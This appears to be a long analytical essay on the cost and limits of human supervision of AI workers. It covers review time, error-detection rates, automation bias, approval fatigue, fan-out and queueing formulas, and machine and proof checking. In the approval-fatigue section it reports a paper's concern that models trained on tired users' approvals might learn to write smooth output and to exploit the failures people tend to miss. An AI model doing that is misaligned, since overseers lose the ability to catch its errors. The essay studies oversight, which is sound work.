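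Checking a short piece of writing can take almost as long as writing it. AI drafts of replies to patients saved clinicians at one New York health system about 20 seconds per message, or 7%, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Reviewing the drafts may have cancelled out even that saving. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that the 75 professionals in the study used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply, so anyone who read all the drafts would have read five for each reply sent.

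In these measurements, people spent between a quarter and nearly all of the time the work would take without AI. The measurements all come from work that is hard to check by machine, and most involve older models. Even so, the times are far more than the thirty seconds of human time per day's worth of work at which supervision would hardly matter.

### The cost of each correct result

If a person checks every attempt, a hundred attempts cost $100v$ to check and produce $100p$ correct results. The checking cost per correct result is therefore

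$$\frac{v}{p}$$

This holds even when failures cluster in certain kinds of task, as long as the firm can drop those tasks or give them to people. But retrying one task until it succeeds takes $1/p$ attempts on average only if every attempt has the same chance of success, and the retries never end if the model always fails that task.

The table applies the formula to GDPval's 109 minutes. The last column adds GPT-5's running time and compares the total with the 404 minutes an unaided expert needs. The calculation assumes the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, and never accepts a bad one.

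| Success rate | Checking time per correct result | Speed compared with an unaided expert |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 279 minutes | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 182 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 80% | 136 minutes | 2.8 times |
| 95% | 115 minutes | 3.4 times |
| 100% | 109 minutes | 3.6 times |

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts when only running time was counted. With review time included, using GPT-5 made experts 1.39 times as fast if they kept retrying the model, or 1.12 times as fast if they tried it once and did the work themselves when it failed. With GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, experts who kept retrying would have worked at less than half their normal speed.

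Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that review time alone caps the gain at 3.6 times, however good the model gets. A better model can bring $v/p$ down towards $v$ but never below it. Once most results are correct, a firm that still checks everything can raise its supervision limit much further only by shortening each check.

The success rate also depends on how demanding the client is. GDPval counted a result as a failure whenever graders didn't prefer it to the professional's version. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's failures, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human version. They called about 29% of the failures bad or catastrophic, including 3% that were catastrophic, so at most 18% of all results were unfit for use. A firm that accepts any usable work would need about 133 minutes of checking per result instead of 279.

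### How long to check

A reviewer can usually catch more errors by spending longer, so the checking cost and the detection rate depend on each other. Lijo models the check as a search. If a fault is present, the reviewer has the same chance of finding it in every minute and takes $a$ minutes on average. A check that lasts $v$ minutes then catches a share

$$d = 1 - e^{-v/a}$$

of the faults. With $a$ = 5, a five-minute check catches 63% of them and a fifteen-minute check 95%.

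The best length for a check depends on how common faults are and how much harm they do. Let $L$ be the loss per error and $R$ the time needed to repair a fault that the reviewer finds, both in minutes. The total cost is lowest when

$$v = a \ln\frac{(1-p)(L-R)}{a}$$

In Lijo's example, an uncaught fault wastes ten hours and a repair takes ten minutes. The best check lasts about 16 minutes if 80% of results are correct and about 4 minutes if 98% are. In both cases, 0.85% of all results are faulty and get past the reviewer. A better model speeds up the work but doesn't make the final results more accurate, because a sensible reviewer checks its work less. Accuracy improves only when faults become so rare that checking takes more time than it saves.

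When errors become ten times rarer, the same reviewer can check nearly four times as many results, so the supervision limit rises substantially but less than proportionally. The exact figures assume that every minute of checking is equally productive, which is unlikely when the reviewer is tired.

Trusting the AI worker too much makes the work look more efficient than it is. Suppose that 80% of results are correct but the reviewer believes that 98% are. The reviewer checks for 4 minutes instead of 16, and ten times as many faults get through. This appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but the total loss, including the damage from uncaught faults, rises by the equivalent of 33.5 minutes. Lijo found the same pattern in an experiment in which an AI model reviewed short financial briefs. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures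 in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

### How many errors people miss

Suppose that 80% of results are correct and the reviewer catches 70% of the faults. Out of 100 results, 20 are faulty. The reviewer rejects 14 of these and accepts the other 6 along with the 80 good ones, so about 7% of the accepted results are faulty. The general formula is

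$$\frac{(1-p)(1-d)}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

Without any check, the share would be 20%. Reviewers in several recent experiments caught far fewer than 70% of the errors.

In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four drafts contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a detection rate of 25% to 35%. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% considered the drafts safe. All but one doctor sent at least one reply that contained an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

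*EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Larger errors were easier to spot. The experts caught 29% of ratings that were two points off and 55% of those four points off.

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* studied people who could ask a chatbot for help with reasoning problems. The researchers secretly varied whether the chatbot was right. In an experiment with 359 participants, people who consulted it followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. In another experiment, a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable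 to cognitive surrender, study finds*. These participants wanted help and had no duty to check, so the study probably understates what a professional reviewer would catch.

Reviewers can do much better when errors are visible on the page. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, which amounts to a detection rate of about 88%. The paper also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what isn't there. In simulations, clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft.

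The table shows what these detection rates would mean for an AI worker whose results are correct 80% of the time. It leaves out correct results that reviewers reject by mistake.

| What people checked | Source | Share of errors caught | Faulty share of accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from speech recognition | *For the record* | 88% | 3% |
| Ratings of teaching videos | *EduPanel* | 44% | 12% |
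| Reasoning problems, with bonus and feedback | PsyPost | 42% | 13% |
| Replies to patients | epocrates | 25–35% | 14–16% |
| Reasoning problems, without either | PsyPost | 20% | 17% |

In the last two rows, human review removes at most 35% of the faulty results. A firm in that position pays to check everything and still has an error rate close to what it would have without review. All of these were experiments or simulations, though, and people have less reason to look for mistakes that won't hurt them.

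Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, helps explain the low rates. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to read, along with ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, and then the researchers mixed in wrong ones. The share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggested rating was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

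The bias towards accepting AI output seems to be strongest when the output is hardest to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise concludes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to confirm independently. If so, a legal memo, which takes more effort to check than a sudoku, is also more likely to contain errors after the check.

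Some studies found much less harm from wrong AI advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reported a trial in which doctors made an error by adopting wrong AI advice in only 0.2% of cases, and AI assistance made them more accurate overall. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that West Point cadets switched from their own answer to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts gave up a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). Time pressure made these mistakes larger but no more frequent.

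Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. The two medical studies express the harm as a share of all cases, including the many in which the AI was right, while the detection rates in the table cover only cases in which it was wrong. If the AI was wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who followed all of its wrong advice would be misled in only 1% of cases. Another possible reason is that the cadets and the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had formed their own view before they saw the AI's, which gave them something to compare it with.

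Reviewers of subjective work may not agree on what counts as a fault. When METR's four maintainers reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. GDPval's graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Rejecting good work also adds to the cost of checking. If reviewers wrongly reject a share $f$ of the correct results, the checking cost per correct result rises from $v/p$ to $v/(p(1-f))$. If all of the maintainers' rejections of human changes were mistakes, $f$ would be 32% and the cost would rise by nearly half.

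### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

Most of these experiments tested people on a limited number of cases, but a supervisor may do the job for years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight gradually degrades the abilities it requires.

An AI worker may ask for permission each time it wants to edit a file or run a command. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, and the person receiving them usually has other work to do, so approval fatigue sets in and they start approving without reading. The record of an AI worker's plans, tool calls and reasoning also grows faster than anyone can follow, so people take shortcuts, such as assuming that an AI worker will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passed its tests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns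 that it can set in unnoticed long before anything fails.

Loss of skill takes longer. Mitchell and colleagues build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong. A lawyer who stops writing memos may slowly lose the sense of what a good one should include, and a trainee who has never written one may never acquire it. In Dratsch's results, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the right rating when the AI suggested a wrong one, which gives a rough idea of how much a loss of skill could matter.

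Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train models partly on signals from users, including approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make errors harder to notice. A model might also learn which failures people tend to miss.

The paper argues from other people's research, in fields from aviation to software, and doesn't follow any group of supervisors over time, so the claim that years of supervising AI workers lower a person's detection rate is plausible but untested. Evidence from open-source software is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of ordinary code changes in AI research projects, but less than 30% of the changes from developers who ran fleets of agents. *3100 Opinions on Code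 Review in an AI World* (2026) found that skipping review had become less common. In May 2025, 34% of the projects that received changes from AI agents merged all of them without review, but by February 2026 only 13% did. Neither result shows how carefully the reviewers read the changes.

Mitchell and colleagues reply to three objections. One is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. Another is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. They agree that these are needed but argue that explanations can mislead. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

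The third objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. The reply is that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. But weaker oversight can matter less even if AI workers still make mistakes. If their success rate rose from 80% to 98% while reviewers' detection rate for errors fell from 70% to 35%, the faulty share of accepted results would still drop from 7% to about 1.3%. Tired reviewers are a serious problem for a firm only if their attention declines faster than the number of errors, or if the remaining errors are much more harmful.

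The paper groups its remedies into six kinds:

- **Friction at important moments.** A supervisor might have to write down their own answer before seeing the AI worker's, or explain what evidence would change their mind.
- **Fewer and better requests for approval.** AI workers act freely within set limits, finish a whole piece of work before asking for review, and leave routine checks to software.
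- **Monitoring of the reviewers.** Managers watch for signs such as review times that fall while approvals stay constant, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.
- **Training.** Supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI, and learn to recognise typical AI errors and their own lapses in attention.
- **Breaks and rotation.** Nobody reviews for too long at a stretch or works only with AI.
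- **Suitable roles.** Reviewers have the right expertise, don't benefit from approving the work, and have no targets that reward speed over care.

Better requests for approval could save supervisors time, but most of the other remedies take more. Writing down an answer first makes each check longer. If supervisors spend a tenth of their hours practising without AI, the supervision limit falls by a tenth unless the practice makes them faster. A firm that adopted the whole list would catch more errors, but it might need more supervisors for the same number of AI workers. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that early evidence suggests users may dislike systems that discourage them from relying on AI.

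Planting errors is the only one of these remedies that measures the detection rate directly, but the measurement can take months. To estimate a rate of about 70% to within 10 percentage points, a firm needs results from around 80 planted errors. A person approving short requests could see that many in a few days. A reviewer of GDPval-sized work checks about four deliverables a day, so with an error planted in every tenth one, reaching 80 would take around nine months.

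## How many AI workers one person can supervise

The number of AI workers one person can supervise depends on how long each check takes and how long the workers can run alone. In OpenAI's GDPval test, judging one result took 109 minutes on average. At that pace, a supervisor can't keep up with even one AI worker that delivers a result every five minutes, but could look after about 23 that each run for 40 hours between results.

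### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers met this problem when they wanted one person to operate several robots at once. Olsen and Goodrich, two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a way to measure it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). A robot's neglect time, $t_N$, is how long it can work without attention before its performance suffers. Its interaction time, $t_I$, is how long the operator then has to spend on it. The fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can handle:

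$$F = \frac{t_N + t_I}{t_I}$$

Suppose an AI worker runs for 60 minutes and then needs six minutes of a supervisor's time. The fan-out is 66/6, or 11. The supervisor deals with one AI worker while the other ten run, and finishes with the 11th just as the first completes its next hour. The supervision load is 0.1, which gives a supervision limit of ten. The supervision limit is one lower than the fan-out because it includes only the AI workers that are running.

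Neglect time does not distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator is willing to leave it alone. A robot may be able to act alone for an hour in a place where nobody would want to leave it for a minute. Olsen and Wood later based the formula on activity time, the time a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can actually manage alone from the time its operator believes it can. The robot's actual ability sets an upper bound, and in the study both older models overestimated how many robots a person could handle.

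The same gap can lead a supervisor of AI workers to underestimate or overestimate their fan-out. Someone who checks an AI worker every ten minutes when it could have run for an hour has a fan-out of 2.7 instead of 11. Someone who leaves it alone for three hours has an apparent fan-out of 31, but if it goes wrong after the first hour, two-thirds of the work is worthless.

### Queues and interruptions

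The formula assumes that AI workers finish neatly in turn, one every six minutes. In practice three may finish together, and then none may need the supervisor for the next half hour. Queueing theory has a standard model for this, which originally described a mechanic who looks after several machines that break down at random. With $N$ machines, the share of time in which the mechanic has nothing to do is

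$$P_0 = \left[\sum_{k=0}^{N} \frac{N!}{(N-k)!}\left(\frac{t_I}{t_N}\right)^{k}\right]^{-1}$$

and the average number of machines running is $(1-P_0)\,t_N/t_I$. The table applies the model to the AI workers in the example. It assumes that their running times and the supervisor's attention times follow exponential distributions, with averages of 60 and six minutes.

| AI workers started | Share of time the supervisor is busy | AI workers running, on average | Average wait for the supervisor |
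|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 4.4 | 3 minutes |
| 8 | 66% | 6.6 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | 84% | 8.4 | 13 minutes |
| 15 | 96% | 9.6 | 27 minutes |
| 20 | 99.8% | 10.0 | 54 minutes |

With 11 AI workers, each finished piece of work waits an average of 13 minutes for the supervisor, even though the supervisor is free for about a sixth of the day. Going from 11 to 20 AI workers adds only 1.6 to the average number running at any moment.

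Whether this matters depends mostly on how urgent the work is, because an AI worker that is waiting for an answer uses hardly any chip time. The chips can serve other requests in the meantime. If the work can wait, a supervisor could sensibly start 20 AI workers to be sure of always having something to check, and accept that half of them stand idle. For urgent work, an average wait of nearly an hour would be much harder to accept.

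The supervisor also has to recall what each AI worker was doing. If that takes three minutes every time, each run needs nine minutes of attention instead of six, and the number of workers one supervisor can keep running falls from ten to 6.7. Longer runs reduce this loss. With four-hour runs that need 24 minutes of checking, the same three minutes lower the maximum only to 8.9. But a misunderstanding in the first ten minutes can then waste four hours.

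If two supervisors jointly handle 22 AI workers, the average wait for a supervisor falls from 13 minutes to nine, because one can step in while the other is busy. But both supervisors have to understand all 22 tasks. In law or engineering, understanding a colleague's task could easily take longer than the four minutes saved.

### Remote staff for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies already run large fleets of machines with a small remote staff. In February 2026, Waymo, the leading operator in the US, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. Each week the fleet drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides, or about 34 rides for each hour of a remote assistant's time.

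The ratio is lower if only moving cars are counted. The cars drive four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If they average 15 to 20 miles an hour, between 1,200 and 1,600 of them are moving at any moment, or 17 to 23 per remote assistant. This is the fairer figure to compare with a count of running AI workers.

Waymo can cover so many cars because its remote staff don't watch them. The company told Congress that these workers do not passively monitor live feeds, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. In a letter quoted by Futurism, Waymo explained that the driving software sends a specific request when it needs information and can use or reject the advice.

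A person who has to watch a car continuously can supervise only one, or perhaps a few if they can follow several video feeds, so the fan-out (the number of cars per person) is low. A person who only answers requests gives no time to a car that doesn't need help. If each car needed one minute of help after every hour of driving, the fan-out would be 61. A company would still want to stay well below 61, because a car stopped in traffic can't wait 13 minutes for help.

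The true number of cars one person can supervise is unknown because the operators don't publish how often their cars need help. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies about the frequency of human intervention in February 2026, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Based on Waymo's figures, even if all 70 people were busy all the time, they could give each ride less than two minutes on average. They may be busy for only a small part of the time.

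This arrangement works only if the car can detect that it is in difficulty and do something safe, such as stopping, until help arrives. In most office work, waiting safely is easy, but detecting the difficulty is harder, because an AI worker that has misread its instructions has no reason to ask about them. Its supervisor therefore has to check finished work as well as answer questions, so 43 to one is a poor guide to how many AI workers an office supervisor could handle.

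### Agent hours at Anthropic

The most detailed figures for office work come from Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which combined employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, surveys and interviews with 17 employees. By August 2026, the AI agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026).

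These ratios depend on what is counted, and *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, lists the rules. Agent hours cover only sessions that an employee started and took part in, so they leave out agents that run entirely on their own. They include time spent generating text and using tools, but not waits of more than 30 minutes. They also include the hours of subagents, the extra copies that an agent starts to handle parts of its job. Human hours are the number of employees multiplied by 40 hours a week.

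An employee who talks to one agent while it runs five subagents would therefore count as six to one, despite following only one conversation. If employees worked 60 hours a week, the company-wide ratio would be four to one. The ratio still shows that a large organisation can run several AI workers per employee, but not that each employee closely supervises six.

### What idle agents prove

*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents in these sessions spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for agent output.

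The figure is good evidence that a shortage of chips wasn't what slowed these sessions, because even an infinitely fast model would have shortened them by only a fifth. It is also a reason for caution about the six-to-one ratio, which may include waits shorter than 30 minutes. In the extreme case, where 80% of the counted hours were waiting time, the agents would have been busy for only 1.2 hours per employee hour.

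Idle time is much weaker evidence that employees had no attention to spare, because a session also sits idle while its owner is at lunch, in a meeting or doing something more important. Opening another session takes almost no effort, so a person who keeps ten open and uses two at a time will leave them idle 80% of the time, on average, without being overworked. In the queueing example, a supervisor would have to start 50 AI workers before a lack of attention alone kept them idle 80% of the time.

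Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The idle time doesn't show how a team's output would change with more chips or more people. Adding each separately and measuring output would be a better test of the supervision limit.

Agents can also spend most of their time waiting when they don't need a person's input. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed an overnight run in which AI agents built 11 features for an iPhone app. Another agent managed them and approved their plans, and two AI reviewers checked each feature. The run took 14.6 hours, but the model was working for only 26% of that time. Tests, builds and checks in a phone simulator took up some of the rest. After a few changes to the process, the next run produced twice as many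 features. The process limited the first run, since doubling the output required neither more chips nor more supervisors.

Supervisors waste some of their attention because agents don't signal clearly how urgent a request is. One engineer whom Hochstein quotes complained that a request to open a juice box comes with the same alarm as one about a bleeding finger. The supervisor has to open every request to learn which to answer first, which adds to the switching time.

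### Reading and managing the output

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long each employee would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, assuming 0.75 words per output token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. The hours in the table are the study's results as Hochstein reports them, and the word counts are calculated from those hours at the assumed reading speed.

| Department | Reading time per week | Share of a 40-hour week | Words per week |
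|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% | 180,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% | 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% | 645,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% | 6.4 million |

The 6.4 million words per employee in engineering and research are about 8.5 million tokens. At Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 tokens for eight hours of human thought, each employee's total equals the output of seven full-time workers. This rough check gives a similar order of magnitude to the ratios of agent hours.

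Nobody needs to read all of this text, because much of it consists of commands, discarded drafts and an agent's notes on its own progress. A reviewer usually needs only the final result, so the 424 hours are not an estimate of supervision time. But an engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of the output. In engineering at Anthropic, it is already impossible for people to review everything an agent does, and supervisors have to choose what to look at.

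Employees have responded by spending more effort on managing the agents. This work, called meta-work in the study, rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. An automatic classifier estimated these shares from a sample of 2,000 one-line session summaries. It counted sessions in which people wrote reusable instructions for Claude, planned or reviewed the work of other agents, built monitoring dashboards, or documented ways of working. The shares don't measure how much working time people spent on meta-work. The infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%.

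Meta-work, such as writing standing instructions for agents, may reduce the supervision load later. According to Dominguez, the number of these instructions grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. They partly address Patel's complaint that corrections to a model are lost when a session ends. But the fan-out formula leaves out the time people spend writing them, because that time belongs to no single task. In the example, a supervisor who spent a fifth of the day on instructions and dashboards could keep only eight AI workers running instead of ten, unless that work shortened the checks. Meetings also take time away from supervision, and the median employee spends 20% more time in them than a year ago.

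### Did the quality of Anthropic's code suffer?

Output per person rose in every job the study measured. Compared with December 2025, engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to the code). Data scientists ran 3.1 times as many queries, legal staff processed 3.1 times as many contracts, salespeople closed 1.7 times as many deals, and recruiters made 1.4 times as many hires. The increases were smallest in sales and recruiting, where a buyer or candidate has to agree, and more AI workers can't speed up that decision much.

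Anthropic's business was growing fast at the time, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. To separate the effect of AI, the researchers followed 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents and 74 who had not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions, and adjusted for stable differences between engineers and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Output rose after adoption. The researchers acknowledge that adoption was not random and that more code isn't necessarily better code, as Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out.

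To measure quality, the researchers compared code written by agents with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and directory. Engineers deleted or reverted the two kinds at the same rate. The comparison is well designed because it controls for differences between careful and careless engineers and between old and new parts of the codebase.

Deletions and reverts are still a weak measure of faults. Somebody has to notice a fault before removing it, so faulty code could pass this test because nobody read it. The study also tracked deletions for only 90 days, and engineers may have given agents the easier parts of each job. The result makes it unlikely that agents were filling the codebase with obviously broken code, but many subtle faults could have gone unnoticed.

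The volume of code has since grown further. *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. The company has more than 3,500 employees, 56% of them in technical departments, so the September figure works out to roughly 15 changes a day per technical employee. If they all spent two hours a day on review, each change would get about eight minutes. Many of the changes are probably small or routine, such as added tests, but a twelvefold rise in four months must have reduced the human attention each change gets.

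Lee also reports that the system for storing and merging code became a bottleneck, and that Anthropic replaced Git, the standard tool, with its own. For a while, then, this system limited part of the company's output, and more chips or supervisors would not have helped.

### A software company that doubled its output

Anthropic's staff are unusually skilled with AI, and the company profits from good news about its agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a more ordinary firm, a mid-sized software company. It analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

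Developers at one company produced about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI. The gain grew with continued use, reaching 50% with strict controls for company-wide trends. Working more days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were also larger than before, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and the rates of reverts and later fixes had stayed flat.

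This case is a good test of the supervision limit because the company put no cap on token use. Its developers could have run far more AI workers from the first day, yet output took ten months to double. Part of the delay was due to people learning the tools. Output also rose mostly in newer code repositories and barely in old ones. A likely reason is that much of what a developer needs to know about old code was never written down and is known only to colleagues, so an AI worker can't run alone for as long.

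Human review didn't keep up, even though each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also approved changes without comment more often, which may reflect approval fatigue or better code. If the human-reviewed share fell over the same period that output doubled, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose almost sixfold.

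So the company doubled its output by letting the human attention per change fall. Keeping its old standard of supervision would have required about twice as much reviewing time, or reviews that took half as long. The number of known faults did not rise as attention fell, which is evidence against a fixed supervision limit, since the amount of checking a firm does is partly a choice. But this evidence relies on reverts and later fixes, which have the same weakness here as at Anthropic.

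He and colleagues consider the results an upper bound for the industry because the company was unusually keen on AI and generous with AI tools. They also caution that the number of pull requests is only a proxy for productivity.

### Can the ratio keep rising?

The ratio of AI workers to supervisors does not appear to be fixed. At Anthropic, total agent hours, including those of agents running on their own, first exceeded employees' hours in March 2026. Five months later, agent hours in employee-directed sessions alone were six times employees' hours. Under the fan-out formula, the ratio can rise in three ways: AI workers run longer before they need attention, checks get quicker, or people check less. Longer runs and quicker checks let a supervisor oversee more work to the same standard, but checking less may only shift work to whoever finds the faults later.

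Better models should lengthen the runs. How far this raises the fan-out depends on whether the checks get longer too.

| Time an AI worker runs alone | Attention it then needs | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 minutes | 11 |
| 4 hours | 6 minutes | 41 |
| 4 hours | 12 minutes | 21 |
| 4 hours | 24 minutes | 11 |

If four hours of work take four times as long to check as one hour of work, a longer run only reduces interruptions. For the ratio to rise at the same standard of checking, checking time has to grow more slowly than the work. This is plausible for a program that can be checked with a thorough set of tests, but much less so for a legal memo. Neither Anthropic's study nor He and colleagues' study measured how checking time changes with the length of a run, so neither shows how much of the rise came from longer runs.

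Faster models reduce the number of agents one person can supervise at once. Halving the running time in the one-hour example cuts that number from 11 to six, but the supervisor can still approve just as many results. Speed also explains why GDPval implied a supervision load of 24, while Anthropic's employees could each have several agents running. The number of sound results per hour of supervision would be a better measure of progress than the number of agents per person.

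At least some of the rise comes from less checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that the human review rate for developers with fleets of agents fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to under 30%. The current rate partly reflects who these developers are, since their rate was already low before they had agents. The gap in review rates between AI-written and other changes also disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that the lower rate for AI code has a lot to do with who submits it.

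Companies could find out how much of the rise is real by recording the human time spent on each result and planting errors to measure how many are caught. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public figures on how well people oversee its agents, which would be a start. Such figures would also have to separate the work of human reviewers from the work of AI reviewers. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers took on many more changes while people reviewed a smaller share, and reverts may have stayed flat because of the faults the AI reviewers caught.

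## Replacing human checks with tests, proofs and AI reviewers

If the AI reviewers caught those faults, chips supplied part of that company's supervision. Under the argument's third premise, chips can supply only a limited part. If that premise is wrong and machines can determine whether most results are good, a firm that needs more supervision can buy more chips, and chips again limit how many AI workers it can use.

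### How much the machine has to settle

Take the earlier example of a firm with 1,000 supervisors, enough chips for 50,000 AI workers, and a supervision load of six minutes per hour of AI work. Suppose that one of the six minutes goes on stating the task and the other five on checking the result. If a machine settles a share $m$ of the results and people check only the rest, the load becomes

$$h = \frac{1 + 5(1-m)}{60}$$

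| Share the machine settles | Human attention per hour of AI work | Supervision limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 minutes | 10,000 |
| 50% | 3.5 minutes | 17,000 |
| 80% | 2 minutes | 30,000 |
| 96% | 1.2 minutes | 50,000 |
| 100% | 1 minute | 60,000 |

Machine checks have to settle 96% of the results before chips become the limit. If the remaining results are harder and take people twice as long to check, that share rises to 98%. Even perfect machine checks can't raise the supervision limit above 60,000 AI workers, because people still have to say what they want. Machine checks also use chips, so if checking took a quarter as much computing power as the work itself, the firm could run only 40,000 AI workers.

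An automated check settles a result only if nobody needs to look at the result again after it passes, and few kinds of check are that reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks checks by strength. Formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, come first, followed by computer-run tests and physical experiments. Human judgment and a model's opinion are both in the bottom band.

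### Proofs that nobody has to read

A proof checker is a program that checks whether each step of a mathematical argument follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The argument has to be written in a formal language, and Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. Until recently, writing formal proofs took too much labour for most purposes. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

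On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and a person reading one line every ten seconds would need about 24 working years to read it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another in 28 minutes on 80.

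People still had to confirm that the theorem in the file was the Riemann hypothesis. The formal statement takes only a few lines. It says that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at negative even numbers, and it excludes the input 1, where the function has no finite value. It is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had examined it carefully. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have shaped it to suit this proof.

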